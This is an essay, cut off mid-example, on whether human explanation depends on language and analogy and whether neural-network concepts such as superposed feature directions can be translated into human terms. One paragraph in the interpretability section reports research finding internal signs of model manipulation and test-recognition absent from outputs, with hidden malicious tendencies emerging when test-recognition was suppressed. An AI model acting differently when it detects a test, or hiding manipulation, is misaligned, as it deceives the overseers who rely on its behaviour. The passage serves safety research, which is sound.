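# Language, Analogy and Explanation: Whether AI Systems Could Think in Concepts People Can Understand

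## What an explanation is, and how neural networks hold concepts

People explain things to one another mostly in words. When a mechanic tells a customer why an engine overheats, or a teacher tells a class why the tides rise, they rely on connecting words such as "if", "not" and "because", and on comparisons with things the listener already knows. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, compute with long lists of numbers. This contrast raises two questions. Does human explanation require language and analogy, or are they just the most convenient way to do it? And could the concepts inside a neural network be expressed in a language people share, either by translating them or by training the network to use such a language from the start?

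### Thinking, understanding and explaining

Everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish thinking, understanding and explaining, because a person who can explain something has usually thought it through and understood it. But the three don't always occur together, and language may matter much more to explaining than to thinking or understanding.

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) define thought, without reference to words, as our knowledge of the world and our reasoning over it, including drawing inferences and making predictions. Their clearest example is severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some people with the condition cannot produce or understand sentences, yet they still solve mathematical problems and reason about causes. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these people have thoughts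 but cannot map them onto sentences. In a published reply, *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Jeffrey Watumull argues instead that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves.

Understanding is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. On this view, understanding is a grasp that a person can use in new cases. The philosopher Bradford Skow argues that someone can know an explanation without understanding, as when they know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid but have no idea how acid turns anything red. Others think this standard is too strict, since most people would say they understand why chopping onions makes their eyes water,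 though few could describe the mechanism. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, sides with the stricter view and argues that grasping a property comes down to being able to recognise instances of it. The feeling of understanding does not show whether someone understands, since people commonly believe, wrongly, that they know how a helicopter gets its lift.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person must be able to put their understanding into words. Linda Zagzebski finds it implausible that anyone could understand the US Civil War and be unable to explain it. Alison Hills makes this ability part of the definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists six abilities that Hills considers necessary for understanding why something is so, including following another person's explanation and giving one in one's own words. Stephen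 Grimm allows that understanding can be inarticulate. Daniel Wilkenfeld requires no theory, only a mental representation that the person can adjust and draw useful inferences from. Adopting Hills's definition would more or less settle whether understanding needs language. It seems better to leave that question open and use "understanding" to mean a usable grasp, whether or not the person can put it into words.

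An explanation is an account that one party gives another of why or how something is so. Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, treats understanding as the name for the good that explanations provide in themselves. Passing that understanding from one person to another plausibly requires language. A person can store knowledge in any form their own brain can use later, such as an image or a motor habit, but two people need a form that both can perceive and interpret. Sometimes a drawing is enough. A good map of Midtown Manhattan shows a visitor how the streets are laid out without any commentary. But explanations usually concern what depends on what, which includes what would have happened in other circumstances. Explaining that faulty wiring burned a house down also conveys that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound, and that is hard to show in a drawing. This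 is a reason to suspect that explaining needs language, but it is not proof, and the experiments on teaching without words bear directly on the question.

Words alone do not convey understanding. A traveller can learn that the next train leaves at 4:15 just by hearing it from someone who knows, but a teacher who understands diabetes can say everything correctly and still leave the class without understanding it. Sometimes a single word is enough, as in Grimm's example of a person who arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic". On this position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the explanation works because the listener already has the right conceptual scaffolding. When the listener lacks it, people often use an analogy, which maps relations from a familiar domain to a less familiar one.

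This kind of scaffolding consists of concepts, which are reusable ways of grouping things or situations. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes concepts by their functions. A concept sorts things. "Metro", for example, applies to the systems in Munich and London but not to a bicycle. A concept also makes tasks possible, as when a child who has learned addition gets the right answer to sums she has never seen. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. A neural network might also have concepts that nobody can yet use or talk about, and a listener would have no scaffolding for an explanation that used them.

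### Activations and feature directions

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. The list of numbers a layer holds while processing a piece of input is called an activation. A language model, a network that processes text as a sequence of words and word-pieces, has such a list for every position in the text. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which word-piece is at that position. Each later layer updates the list, and the model uses the final layer's version to compute a score for every possible next piece. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes this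 arrangement.

The simplest guess about where a concept sits in such a list is that each concept has its own neuron. Freiesleben says that for this to be true, the neuron should be active when the concept applies, and removing it should damage the network's ability to do whatever the concept is for. Neurons in image classifiers meet neither condition well. Bau and colleagues compared the activity of single units with the regions of pictures that people had labelled, and even their best examples overlapped with the labels by only about 30 per cent. They matched a unit to a concept if the overlap reached 4 per cent, and in one network as many as 37 units counted as "airplane" units. When a follow-up study removed individual units, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models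 of Superposition* that some neurons in vision networks match a single property, such as a curve at a certain angle, but that this seems rare in large language models.

The alternative is a dense representation, in which the information lies spread over many numbers at once and no single number means anything taken alone. A concept then corresponds to a direction. Three numbers pick out a point in three-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed recipe for moving all three together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write the activation as a sum

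h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where each w is a feature direction, meaning the direction that belongs to one property or concept, and each f says how strongly that property is present. The idea that networks really do work this way, at least approximately, goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". (One view of human thought holds that people's concepts are vectors of this kind too.)

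Suppose a network describes each animal with three numbers and has two concepts, size and tameness. Small animals have negative size, and wild animals have negative tameness. The direction for size is (1, 2, 2), and the direction for tameness is (2, 1, −2). A horse, with size 2 and tameness 1, is described by 2 × (1, 2, 2) + 1 × (2, 1, −2) = (4, 5, 2). The numbers for two other animals are calculated in the same way.

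| Animal | Size | Tameness | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Hamster | −2 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −10 |
| Wild elephant | 6 | −1 | 4 | 11 | 14 |

The first number is 4 every time, so an observer who reads only that number cannot tell a hamster from an elephant. Knowing the recipe does not help, because for any size, some degree of tameness brings the first number to 4. The second and third numbers also mix size and tameness, so they have the same problem.

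We can still recover both concepts from these numbers. To get the size, we multiply each number by the matching number in the size direction, add the results and divide by 9, the direction's squared length (1 + 4 + 4). For the horse, that gives 4×1 + 5×2 + 2×2 = 18, and 18 divided by 9 is 2. The same calculation with the tameness direction gives 4×2 + 5×1 + 2×(−2) = 9, and 9 divided by 9 is 1. Because the two directions are at right angles, neither concept affects the result for the other.

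Anyone who knows the directions can therefore read the network easily, but in a trained network nobody knows them in advance. Elhage and colleagues explain why looking at the numbers one by one often cannot reveal them. One could scramble all the coordinates of a word embedding with an invertible transformation and undo the scrambling in the next weights, and the model would behave identically even though the numbers inside it were different. Concepts in a word embedding therefore have no particular reason to line up with single coordinates. Layers that apply a function to each number separately can push concepts to line up with single neurons, but even there many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

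### Superposition

The animal example used three numbers to represent two concepts. Real networks seem to have more concepts to represent than numbers to do it with. A list of a thousand numbers allows at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and the world contains more than a thousand things worth representing. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Some of the directions then can't be at right angles to each other, so a reading along one of them picks up traces of others, which researchers call interference.

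Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of this, in which a single number stores two concepts. Suppose "written in French" adds 1 and "mentions a dog" subtracts 1. A positive number then means French, a negative number means a dog, and zero means neither. The scheme fails only on a French text that mentions a dog, where the two cancel and both concepts are wrongly read as absent. If each concept appears independently in one text out of a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand texts. Using the number only for French and always guessing "no dog" would be wrong on one text in a hundred. The total squared error of the shared scheme is fifty times smaller.

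The trade-off is worthwhile because the concepts are rare and the reader treats positive and negative numbers differently. With these figures, such a reader recovers about 99 per cent of the variation in each concept. A reader limited to a linear formula (multiply by something, add something) never recovers more than 50 per cent, however rare the concepts are. Linear formulas are a standard way to test whether a concept is present in a network, so a poor result may mean either that the concept is missing or that it is stored in a form the test cannot read.

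Two numbers can hold three concepts if the concepts' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the exact answer. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel to zero, so no method could distinguish that state from one where no concept is present.

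Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own. They trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the original list. When a network had to store five features in two numbers, and the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the experimenters made the features rarer, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions, at first in opposite pairs like French and the dog. A version with a purely linear output never stored extra features.

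How far that carries over to large models is less certain. The researchers called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks. They chose the features in those networks, but the features in a trained language model are unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. One popular tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions were held close to their random starting values scored nearly as well on several common evaluations as fully trained ones. So although researchers understand the geometry well, they often still have to guess which directions a given model uses.

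Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, care about this largely for safety reasons. A model's output need not reveal what drives its behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from a team at Anthropic, reports internal signs of manipulation, and of a model recognising that it was being tested, in cases where neither appeared in the output. Suppressing the signs that the model recognised a test could bring out hidden malicious tendencies. The researchers could read these signs because they were verbalizable, meaning held in a form that the model could report in words, but they say that most of a model's internal representations are not. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to translate activations into written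 descriptions. If such translation works in general, auditors can read a model's reasons much as they would read a report. If it does not, people will have to learn the machine's concepts, build machines that keep to human ones, or trust systems whose reasons they cannot check.

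## The view that explanation depends on shared language and analogy

Many philosophers and psychologists think that explaining involves more than passing on correct information. On their view, a person explains something by showing how it follows from other facts or by comparing it with something familiar, and both require a language that the speaker and listener share. No single thinker holds all of this. Carl Hempel, the philosopher who did most to describe explanation in terms of logic, thought science could always do without analogies, and the main psychological theory of analogy does not depend on Hempel's logic. The strongest case for the view combines Hempel's account with that theory.

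### Explanation as an argument

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops for a moment before it shoots up. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, explain this with an argument. Two of its premises describe the particular case, and the other three are general laws:

1. The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
2. Someone has just put it into hot water.
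3. Glass and mercury both expand when they get warmer.
4. Mercury expands considerably more than glass does.
5. Glass conducts heat poorly.

The tube warms up before the mercury does (by 1, 2 and 5). The tube expands while the mercury stays the same size (by 3), so the mercury has more room and its surface drops. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the tube (by 4), and its surface rises.

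Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an argument of this kind. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include a general law, and the argument must fail without it. The premises must be testable by observation or experiment. They must also be true, not just strongly supported by evidence, so if later evidence refutes one of them, the argument was never a correct explanation. The same argument, given before the thermometer went into the water, would have predicted the drop, so Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form.

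An explanation in this sense consists of sentences. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that people can explain without language, as when a driver shows a mechanic in a Yugoslav garage what has gone wrong with the car. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science*, replied that wordless gestures are not scientific explanations, and that a definition that included them would be seriously inadequate. But the mechanic could still understand the problem even if the driver's gestures are not a scientific explanation.

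Everyday explanations rarely mention laws. Hempel retells a newspaper story about a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The set stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which shut off the heating. That fact is enough for a listener who knows roughly how thermostats work and can fill in the rest. Scriven thought some explanations need no filling in. If your knee catches the table and the ink bottle falls over, you know why the carpet has a stain, and a caveman could be just as certain without any physics. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, defends Hempel by distinguishing scientific explanations from other explanations. For Hempel, understanding an event scientifically means seeing it as an instance of a general pattern, so a scientific explanation has to refer to that pattern. The caveman's explanation may be good without being scientific.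 If so, Hempel's conditions apply to only some of the explanations people give.

### Having a concept

Hempel assumes that people understand the words in the premises. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked what that understanding consists of. One of his examples, in *Inference and Meaning* (1953), is "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet". Sellars thought this inference was good as it stood, while most empirically minded philosophers had treated it as missing a premise, "Whenever it rains the streets will be wet". In his view, people who could not make such inferences would not know what "rain" means, so the inferences are part of the word's meaning.

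Sellars also held that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom, who quotes the phrase in *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories* (2026), has built a general account of concepts on this idea. A parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red may sort colours as accurately as any person. According to Brandom, it still has no concept of red, because it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's coloured". In his view, people share reliable sorting with parrots and artefacts, and it is only half of what an observer needs.

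Understanding what another person says works the same way. According to Brandom (2018), a listener who understands a claim knows what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle the speaker to make it, and what is incompatible with it. For example, anyone who says "This bridge is unsafe" is committed to keeping lorries off it. Cracks in the girders would entitle them to make the claim, which is incompatible with "Any load can cross".

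For Brandom, logical vocabulary lets people state the inferences they make. People can make inferences without it, as when an inspector sees a crack in a bridge girder and closes the road. The word "if" lets the inspector state the inference: "If a girder has a crack, the bridge is unsafe." Others can then dispute it, perhaps by pointing out that hairline cracks are harmless. Without logical words, people could still act on their reasons, but they could hardly examine them together.

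This argument is strong when applied to explaining but weaker when applied to thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues describe people with severe aphasia who can reason about causes even though they can no longer use sentences. This suggests that people who have learned to make an inference can still make it after losing the words. It doesn't refute Brandom, because these people learned their concepts while they still had language.

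### How an analogy works

A listener who lacks a concept also lacks the set of inferences that come with it. A speaker could take a long time to supply these one by one, but an analogy can supply many of them at once. *Structure-Mapping* (1983), by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, sets out a theory of how this works. In this theory, people think of a familiar domain as containing objects, such as the sun and the planets. An attribute describes a single object, as in "the sun is yellow", while a relation connects two or more objects, as in "the planets revolve around the sun". Relations can also connect other relations, as in "the planets revolve around the sun *because* the sun attracts them".

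A person understands an analogy by matching objects in a familiar domain with objects in a new one, then carrying over the relations between the objects but not their attributes. Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system matches the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. They infer that the electrons revolve around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, apply the theory to the usual explanation of electricity, which compares it to water in pipes.

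| Water system | Electric circuit |
|---|---|
| Pipe | Wire |
| Pump or reservoir | Battery |
| Narrow section of pipe | Resistor |
| Pressure difference | Voltage |
| Narrowness of the pipe | Resistance |
| Rate of flow | Current |

Water is wet and transparent, and those attributes stay behind. Two relations carry over. More pressure makes more water flow, so more voltage should make more current flow. A narrower pipe lets less water through, so more resistance should mean less current. Together they give the qualitative content of Ohm's law:

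current = voltage ÷ resistance

The analogy also separates voltage from current, which beginners tend to merge into a single idea of "strength". The corresponding quantities in a water system, pressure and flow, are easy to tell apart because pressure is how hard the water pushes and flow is how much of it passes a point each second.

The familiar side of an analogy usually has far more relations than anyone would want to carry over to the other side. For example, the sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but people who hear the atom compared to the solar system infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electrons, not that it is hotter. Gentner's explanation, the systematicity principle, is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, distance, attraction and orbiting depend on one another, so if a planet were more massive than the sun, the sun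 would revolve around it. Temperature is not part of that system. Similarly, suppose someone explains why a house gets cold in winter by saying that heat is like water. The listener knows that a water vessel may have a lid and that a hole in the vessel lets the water out. They will use the fact about the hole because it connects a cause with an effect.

The water analogy makes it easy to work out what adding a second battery does. The pressure at the bottom of a reservoir depends on the height of the water. If you stack one reservoir on top of another, the height doubles, and so do the pressure and the flow. If you put them side by side, the height and the flow stay the same, but the water lasts longer. Batteries behave the same way. A 1.5-volt battery drives 0.5 amperes through a 3-ohm resistor. Two such batteries connected end to end supply 3 volts and drive 1 ampere, while two connected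 side by side still supply 1.5 volts and drive 0.5 amperes.

Resistors cause more trouble, because people who picture a resistor as an obstruction in a pipe often conclude that two must let less current through than one, however they are connected. That is correct for resistors in a row: two 3-ohm resistors on a 1.5-volt battery carry 0.25 amperes, while one alone would carry 0.5. But if they are side by side, each gets the full 1.5 volts and carries 0.5 amperes, so the total is 1 ampere, twice what one resistor alone would carry. One person whom Gentner and Gentner interviewed made this mistake with the water analogy and corrected it after switching to one in which electricity is a crowd and resistors are gates, where two gates side by side obviously let more people through. More water would also flow through two narrow pipes side by side than through one, so the error came from how this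 person imagined plumbing, and an analogy can convey only what the listener already understands about the familiar domain.

Other errors come from the analogy itself. Hempel compares the law for a fluid moving at moderate speed through a narrow round pipe with the law for current in a wire:

flow = π r⁴ (p₁ − p₂) / (8 l s)

current = π r² (v₁ − v₂) / (l q)

Here r is the radius and l the length. The differences in brackets are the pressure difference and the voltage, s is the viscosity of the fluid, and q measures how strongly the metal resists current. Doubling the length halves both the flow and the current, so the analogy works for length. Doubling the radius multiplies the flow by 16 but the current by only 4. Someone who understood pipes but knew nothing about wires would expect the current to increase 16-fold too, and couldn't discover the mistake from the analogy alone.

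### Whether people could do without analogies

Hempel held that water in a pipe and current in a wire are analogous only in that some of their laws have the same form, so he thought analogies were dispensable. Someone has to know the laws of electricity before they can show that the forms match, and they can then use those laws to explain a current without mentioning water. Hempel also rejected the idea that explaining means reducing things to what is familiar. Everyone is familiar with the dark night sky, but in 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued that the whole sky should be bright at night if the universe were static and stars were spread evenly through it. Hempel explained the darkness by something much less familiar, the expansion of the universe, which weakens the light from distant stars.

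A familiar comparison can also leave people satisfied when they have learned nothing. Some writers tried to explain telepathy by saying that minds are like islands, separate on the surface but joined under the sea. Hempel points out that this comparison gives no reason to expect telepathy and no clue about when it would happen.

The physicist Norman Campbell disagreed about analogies, and made up a small theory to show why. It has two constants, a and b, and two variables, c and d, which are always equal. To connect them with experiments, Campbell stipulated that the resistance of a certain piece of pure metal is (c² + d²)a and that its temperature is cd/b. Since c equals d, the resistance is 2c²a and the temperature is c²/b. Dividing the resistance by the temperature gives 2ab, which is constant. The theory therefore implies the physical law that the resistance of a pure metal is proportional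 to its absolute temperature, but nobody would say that it explains the law. Campbell thought this was because the theory's assumptions are not analogous to any known laws. It seems at least as plausible that the theory doesn't explain the law because Campbell designed it to yield this one law, and it yields nothing else.

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, took up the dispute in *Models and Analogies in Science*, partly as a dialogue between a follower of Campbell and a follower of Pierre Duhem, the French physicist who scorned mechanical models. Her main example compares the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. Molecules share some properties of billiard balls, such as moving and colliding, but not others, such as colour. Hesse was most interested in the properties nobody has yet checked, which she called the neutral analogy. Scientists can use these to decide what to look for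 next, and she argued that equations alone give no comparable guidance. She also proposed that a theoretical explanation redescribes one domain in the vocabulary of another, much as a metaphor does.

Gentner objects that Hesse allowed the matching properties in the two domains to be merely similar. Someone then has to say what makes them similar, presumably by pointing to similar components, and the same question comes up for the components. Gentner avoids this regress by assuming that the relations carried across are identical in both domains, so that "increases with" means the same thing for water as for electricity.

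Hempel agreed that analogies help people discover and grasp laws, and denied only that a finished explanation needs them. His argument is therefore limited to finished explanations. When Johannes Kepler asked how the sun could move the planets from so far away, he had no finished law to use. He turned to light, which also comes from the sun and acts on distant bodies (Gentner and Markman, 1997). A student learning about electricity for the first time is in a similar position. When one person explains something to another, the listener usually doesn't have the laws yet, and a good comparison may be all the speaker can use. It also helps the listener to be given the comparison. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that people often fail to think of a useful parallel even when they have it in memory, because what comes to mind tends to resemble the new case only on the surface.

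George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that analogy runs throughout ordinary thought, because people understand abstract matters through systems of metaphor. English speakers talk about attacking and defending positions in an argument, as if it were a war, and about spending, saving and wasting time, as if it were money. Gentner and Clement cite another of these systems, in which GNP rises and falls. Lakoff and Johnson trace this one to bodily experience, since adding things to a pile makes it higher. But people may talk in these terms without thinking in them. An economist who says that output fell may not be imagining anything moving downwards. Showing that a metaphor shapes thought would require showing that people with different metaphors reach different conclusions, as Gentner and Gentner tried to do for electricity.

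Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander make the boldest claim, arguing in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013) that analogy is the core of all thinking because we apply a concept to a new case by seeing how it resembles earlier ones. A small child's concept of "mummy" starts with one person and grows, one comparison at a time, to include other children's mothers, animal mothers and eventually phrases such as "mother tongue". This is a plausible account of how concepts grow, but it does little to show that explanation needs language. If recognising a second dog as a dog counts as analogy, then dogs and image classifiers can make analogies without language.

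### Shared practice and the first explanation

Inferences and comparisons both fail if the speaker and the listener mean different things by their words. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked what could prevent that. He imagined a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well as far as 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. The numbers he has seen so far fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". The teacher could add a rule for interpreting the first rule, but the pupil could misunderstand that as well. For Wittgenstein, 1,004 is a mistake because of a practice in which people train one another to go on in a certain way and correct those who don't.

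Wittgenstein makes a related argument about words that only one person could understand. He imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. If only the writer's impression decides whether today's sensation is the same one, whatever seems right to the writer is right, and Wittgenstein concludes that we can't speak of "right" here at all. Philosophers still disagree about whether he thought a practice needs a whole community or only a regular use that others could in principle learn. Even on the weaker reading, no word can have a meaning that only its user could understand.

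The main objection to this view is that if people can understand a thing only by comparing it with something familiar, nobody could have understood the first thing, because there was nothing to compare it with. Wittgenstein would answer that explanations come to an end and that training comes before them. Adults teach a child the word "red" without explaining it. They point to red things, the child copies them, and they correct the child until it uses the word as they do.

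Gentner's psychological account avoids the regress differently. She and Ken Forbus watched someone try to work out how water behaves in a pipe that suddenly narrows. The learner began with near-identical cases, such as a hose with a constriction in it, and later used analogies, such as a train speeding up and slowing down. Finally, the learner stated a general law, that water speeds up in the narrow part and its pressure drops. If learning usually goes this way, it begins with noticing that one thing looks and behaves like another, which takes no analogy in Gentner's sense. Once people have the general law, they can apply it without the analogies. Lakoff and Johnson also think metaphors rest on what people learn from having bodies, which is not itself metaphorical.

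Each of these answers includes the concession that people acquire some understanding by perception, practice or training before anyone explains anything to them. Gentner's theory also requires a learner who already grasps relations such as "causes" and "increases with", since otherwise the learner would have no relations to carry over from a familiar case to a new one. The claim that all understanding depends on analogy therefore looks false. These points are still compatible with the more modest claim that people explain unfamiliar things to one another by building on what they already share.

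### What the view implies for AI

If this more modest claim is right, people might be able to predict what an AI system will do without being able to explain it. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to assess loan applications, and its engineers find a feature direction, which they label 4,017, that matches no concept anyone has. Whenever the reading along it goes above 3, the network refuses the loan. The engineers can predict refusals reliably, but if an applicant asks why the bank turned her down, they can tell her only that her reading on direction 4,017 was above 3.

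Hempel's four conditions do not rule this out as an explanation, because the refusal follows from a general law about readings above 3 and a fact about this applicant. But the conditions may be too weak. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer by the same kind of argument, and the barometer does not explain the storm. So the case for "predicted but not explained" has to rest on something other than Hempel's conditions. Direction 4,017, like the letters in Campbell's theory, yields the right result but connects with nothing else people know. In Brandom's terms, the engineers respond to it as the parrot responds to red. They can't tell the applicant what else the reading implies about her, what would have lowered it or what it rules out.

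The engineers could also discover that the reading goes up with irregular income, that it affects the interest rate the network offers, and that it is never high for people with a guarantor. Each discovery adds an inference. On Brandom's account, someone who has mastered enough of these inferences has the concept, and can then coin a word for it and teach it to others. The view therefore raises a problem only for systems whose concepts people cannot learn in this way, because the inferences are too many or too complex for a human mind. Hu's reading of Hempel allows for such concepts. Hu proposes that an explanation is objectively good if it would give understanding to ideal scientists, who can judge every premise and follow every step. A network might have an explanation that meets this standard but that no actual person can follow.

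Wittgenstein's argument about the diary gives this view less support than it may seem to, because it concerns a sign that only its user could check. Engineers can record a network's activations, compare them across cases and change them to see what happens, so an unfamiliar concept inside a network is not private in his sense. Brandom's account does not rule out concepts in machines either. Brandom (2008) writes that philosophers ask what counts as conceptual understanding, while empirical disciplines ask how creatures come to have it, or which abilities that people can build into artefacts might produce it. A language model will write that scarlet things are red and that red things are not green, which the parrot cannot do, but this does not show whether the same connections hold among the directions the model computes with.

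The AI researcher Walid Saba takes a much stronger position in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine CACM. Saba imagines two robots that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has explicit rules for adding and multiplying, and can explain its answer by citing them. The other has learned from examples and looks for similar sums it has seen, so it has no rules to cite. Saba concludes that neural networks contain no concepts people could understand, because they break their inputs into tiny components and lose the originals. He also predicted that they would never plan or reason, but later models have done so. His argument about concepts is also wrong as a general claim. For instance, the three numbers that described a horse still gave exact readings of its size and tameness. However, people already had those two concepts, whereas the same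 calculation for a direction like 4,017 gives an exact reading of something nobody has a word for.

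## The view that people can understand without words

Even if explaining requires a shared language, people have to learn some things by perception, practice or training before anyone can explain anything to them. Some philosophers and scientists think that much of adults' understanding stays wordless, including experts' understanding of physics and mathematics.

### Skills that people cannot describe

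The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. Witty people make good jokes and recognise bad ones, but they can't list the rules they follow. Ryle was attacking the theory that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly, so the theory would require them to consult another rule first, and another before that, and they could never begin to act.

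Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the curve brings the bicycle upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve needs to be only a quarter as sharp. Few cyclists know this rule, and Polanyi pointed out that learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

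Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001) that cyclists do know a truth, namely that *this* is a way to ride a bicycle. They may be right, but the sentence doesn't help a listener who can't see what "this" refers to. A stronger reason for caution is that riding takes only a limited kind of understanding. Cyclists can ride around bends they have never seen before, but many couldn't predict how a bicycle with a longer frame would handle.

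People can also pass on some of this knowledge without describing it. Ryle thought a boy could learn chess without hearing any of the rules, by watching games and noticing which of his own moves the other players rejected. Polanyi observed that people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. A witness can still give the police a likeness by picking out the right nose and mouth from a collection of pictures. But neither the boy's skill nor the likeness explains why something is so.

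The philosopher Henk de Regt thinks that skill matters in theoretical science too. In his account, which he first developed with Dennis Dieks, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a swarm of molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will make the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. De Regt argues that Hempel's account leaves this skill out. Somebody has to choose the simplifications that connect a general law to a particular gas, and they can't do that just by following rules. This is a good argument that understanding takes more than having the right sentences. It doesn't show that scientists could do without the sentences, since de Regt also says that understanding a phenomenon requires an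 explanation based on an intelligible theory.

### Whether a theory needs a picture

Scientists differ in what makes a theory intelligible to them. The British physicist Lord Kelvin said he needed mechanical models. To illustrate the theory of how crystals stretch and bend, he imagined eight rigid balls at the corners of a box, joined by enough coil springs to give the 18 independent constants the theory required. Pierre Duhem, the French physicist whose followers appear in Hesse's dialogue, objected that the model could not explain elasticity, because the springs are themselves elastic. Kelvin found the model instructive, though he did not claim that crystals contain springs.

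*Duhem on Maxwell* (Ariew and Barker, 1986) describes Duhem's view that a physical theory should classify experimental laws by deducing them from a few hypotheses. He thought a theory should not try to explain the laws, because that would mean saying what matter is really made of, and physicists would then have to settle metaphysical questions on which nobody agrees. He also thought that models add nothing to the deductions and that English physicists built them "for the pleasure of the imagination".

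Duhem thought models played only a small part in discovery, and that people often credit a model with a discovery made before it. J. H. van 't Hoff, for example, worked out his early theory of osmotic pressure from thermodynamics, and the pictures of colliding molecules came later. Duhem thought much more highly of analogies between two sets of laws, which he considered perhaps the most reliable method physicists had for constructing theories. Georg Ohm, for instance, applied Joseph Fourier's equations for heat conduction to electricity. Once both theories exist, however, neither depends on the other.

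Norman Campbell, who invented the theory with the letters *a* to *d*, called it false and misleading to say that physicists can discard an analogy once they have the theory. He thought theories without analogies were worthless, partly because an analogy guides how the theory later develops. But according to the encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Norman Robert (1880–1949)*, he gave analogy a less central role in mathematical theories, where simplicity and elegance serve some of the same purposes. The entry's example is the displacement current, a term that James Clerk Maxwell added to the equations of electricity and magnetism, making them symmetrical.

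Duhem used Maxwell's displacement current as an example of how not to do physics. Ariew and Barker report his complaint that no clearly observed phenomenon had required the term when Maxwell introduced it. But it led Maxwell to predict electromagnetic waves, which Heinrich Hertz detected about twenty years later. Maxwell had tried to explain electricity by motions in a fluid that filled all space. Physicists have since given up the fluid and kept the equations, so Duhem seems to have been right about the finished theory, even though he misjudged Maxwell.

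Duhem rejects mechanical models but keeps language and logic, so his argument does little to show that people can understand without words. A theory without its models is still a set of statements, and he held that a physicist learns nothing from an equation unless someone says which measurable quantity each letter stands for and which hypotheses led to the equation. Kelvin's case is better evidence for wordless understanding, because he had the equations and still felt that he didn't grasp the theory until he could picture a mechanism.

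### What a diagram makes easier

Kelvin may just have had a taste for machinery, but there is a more general reason why a picture can help. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two ways in which representations can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if people can infer everything in one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy with one is also quick and easy with the other. A diagram and a paragraph can meet the first condition without meeting the second. One of their examples is a problem about pulleys:

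1. A rope runs over pulley A. The first weight hangs from its left end, and its right end supports part of the second weight.
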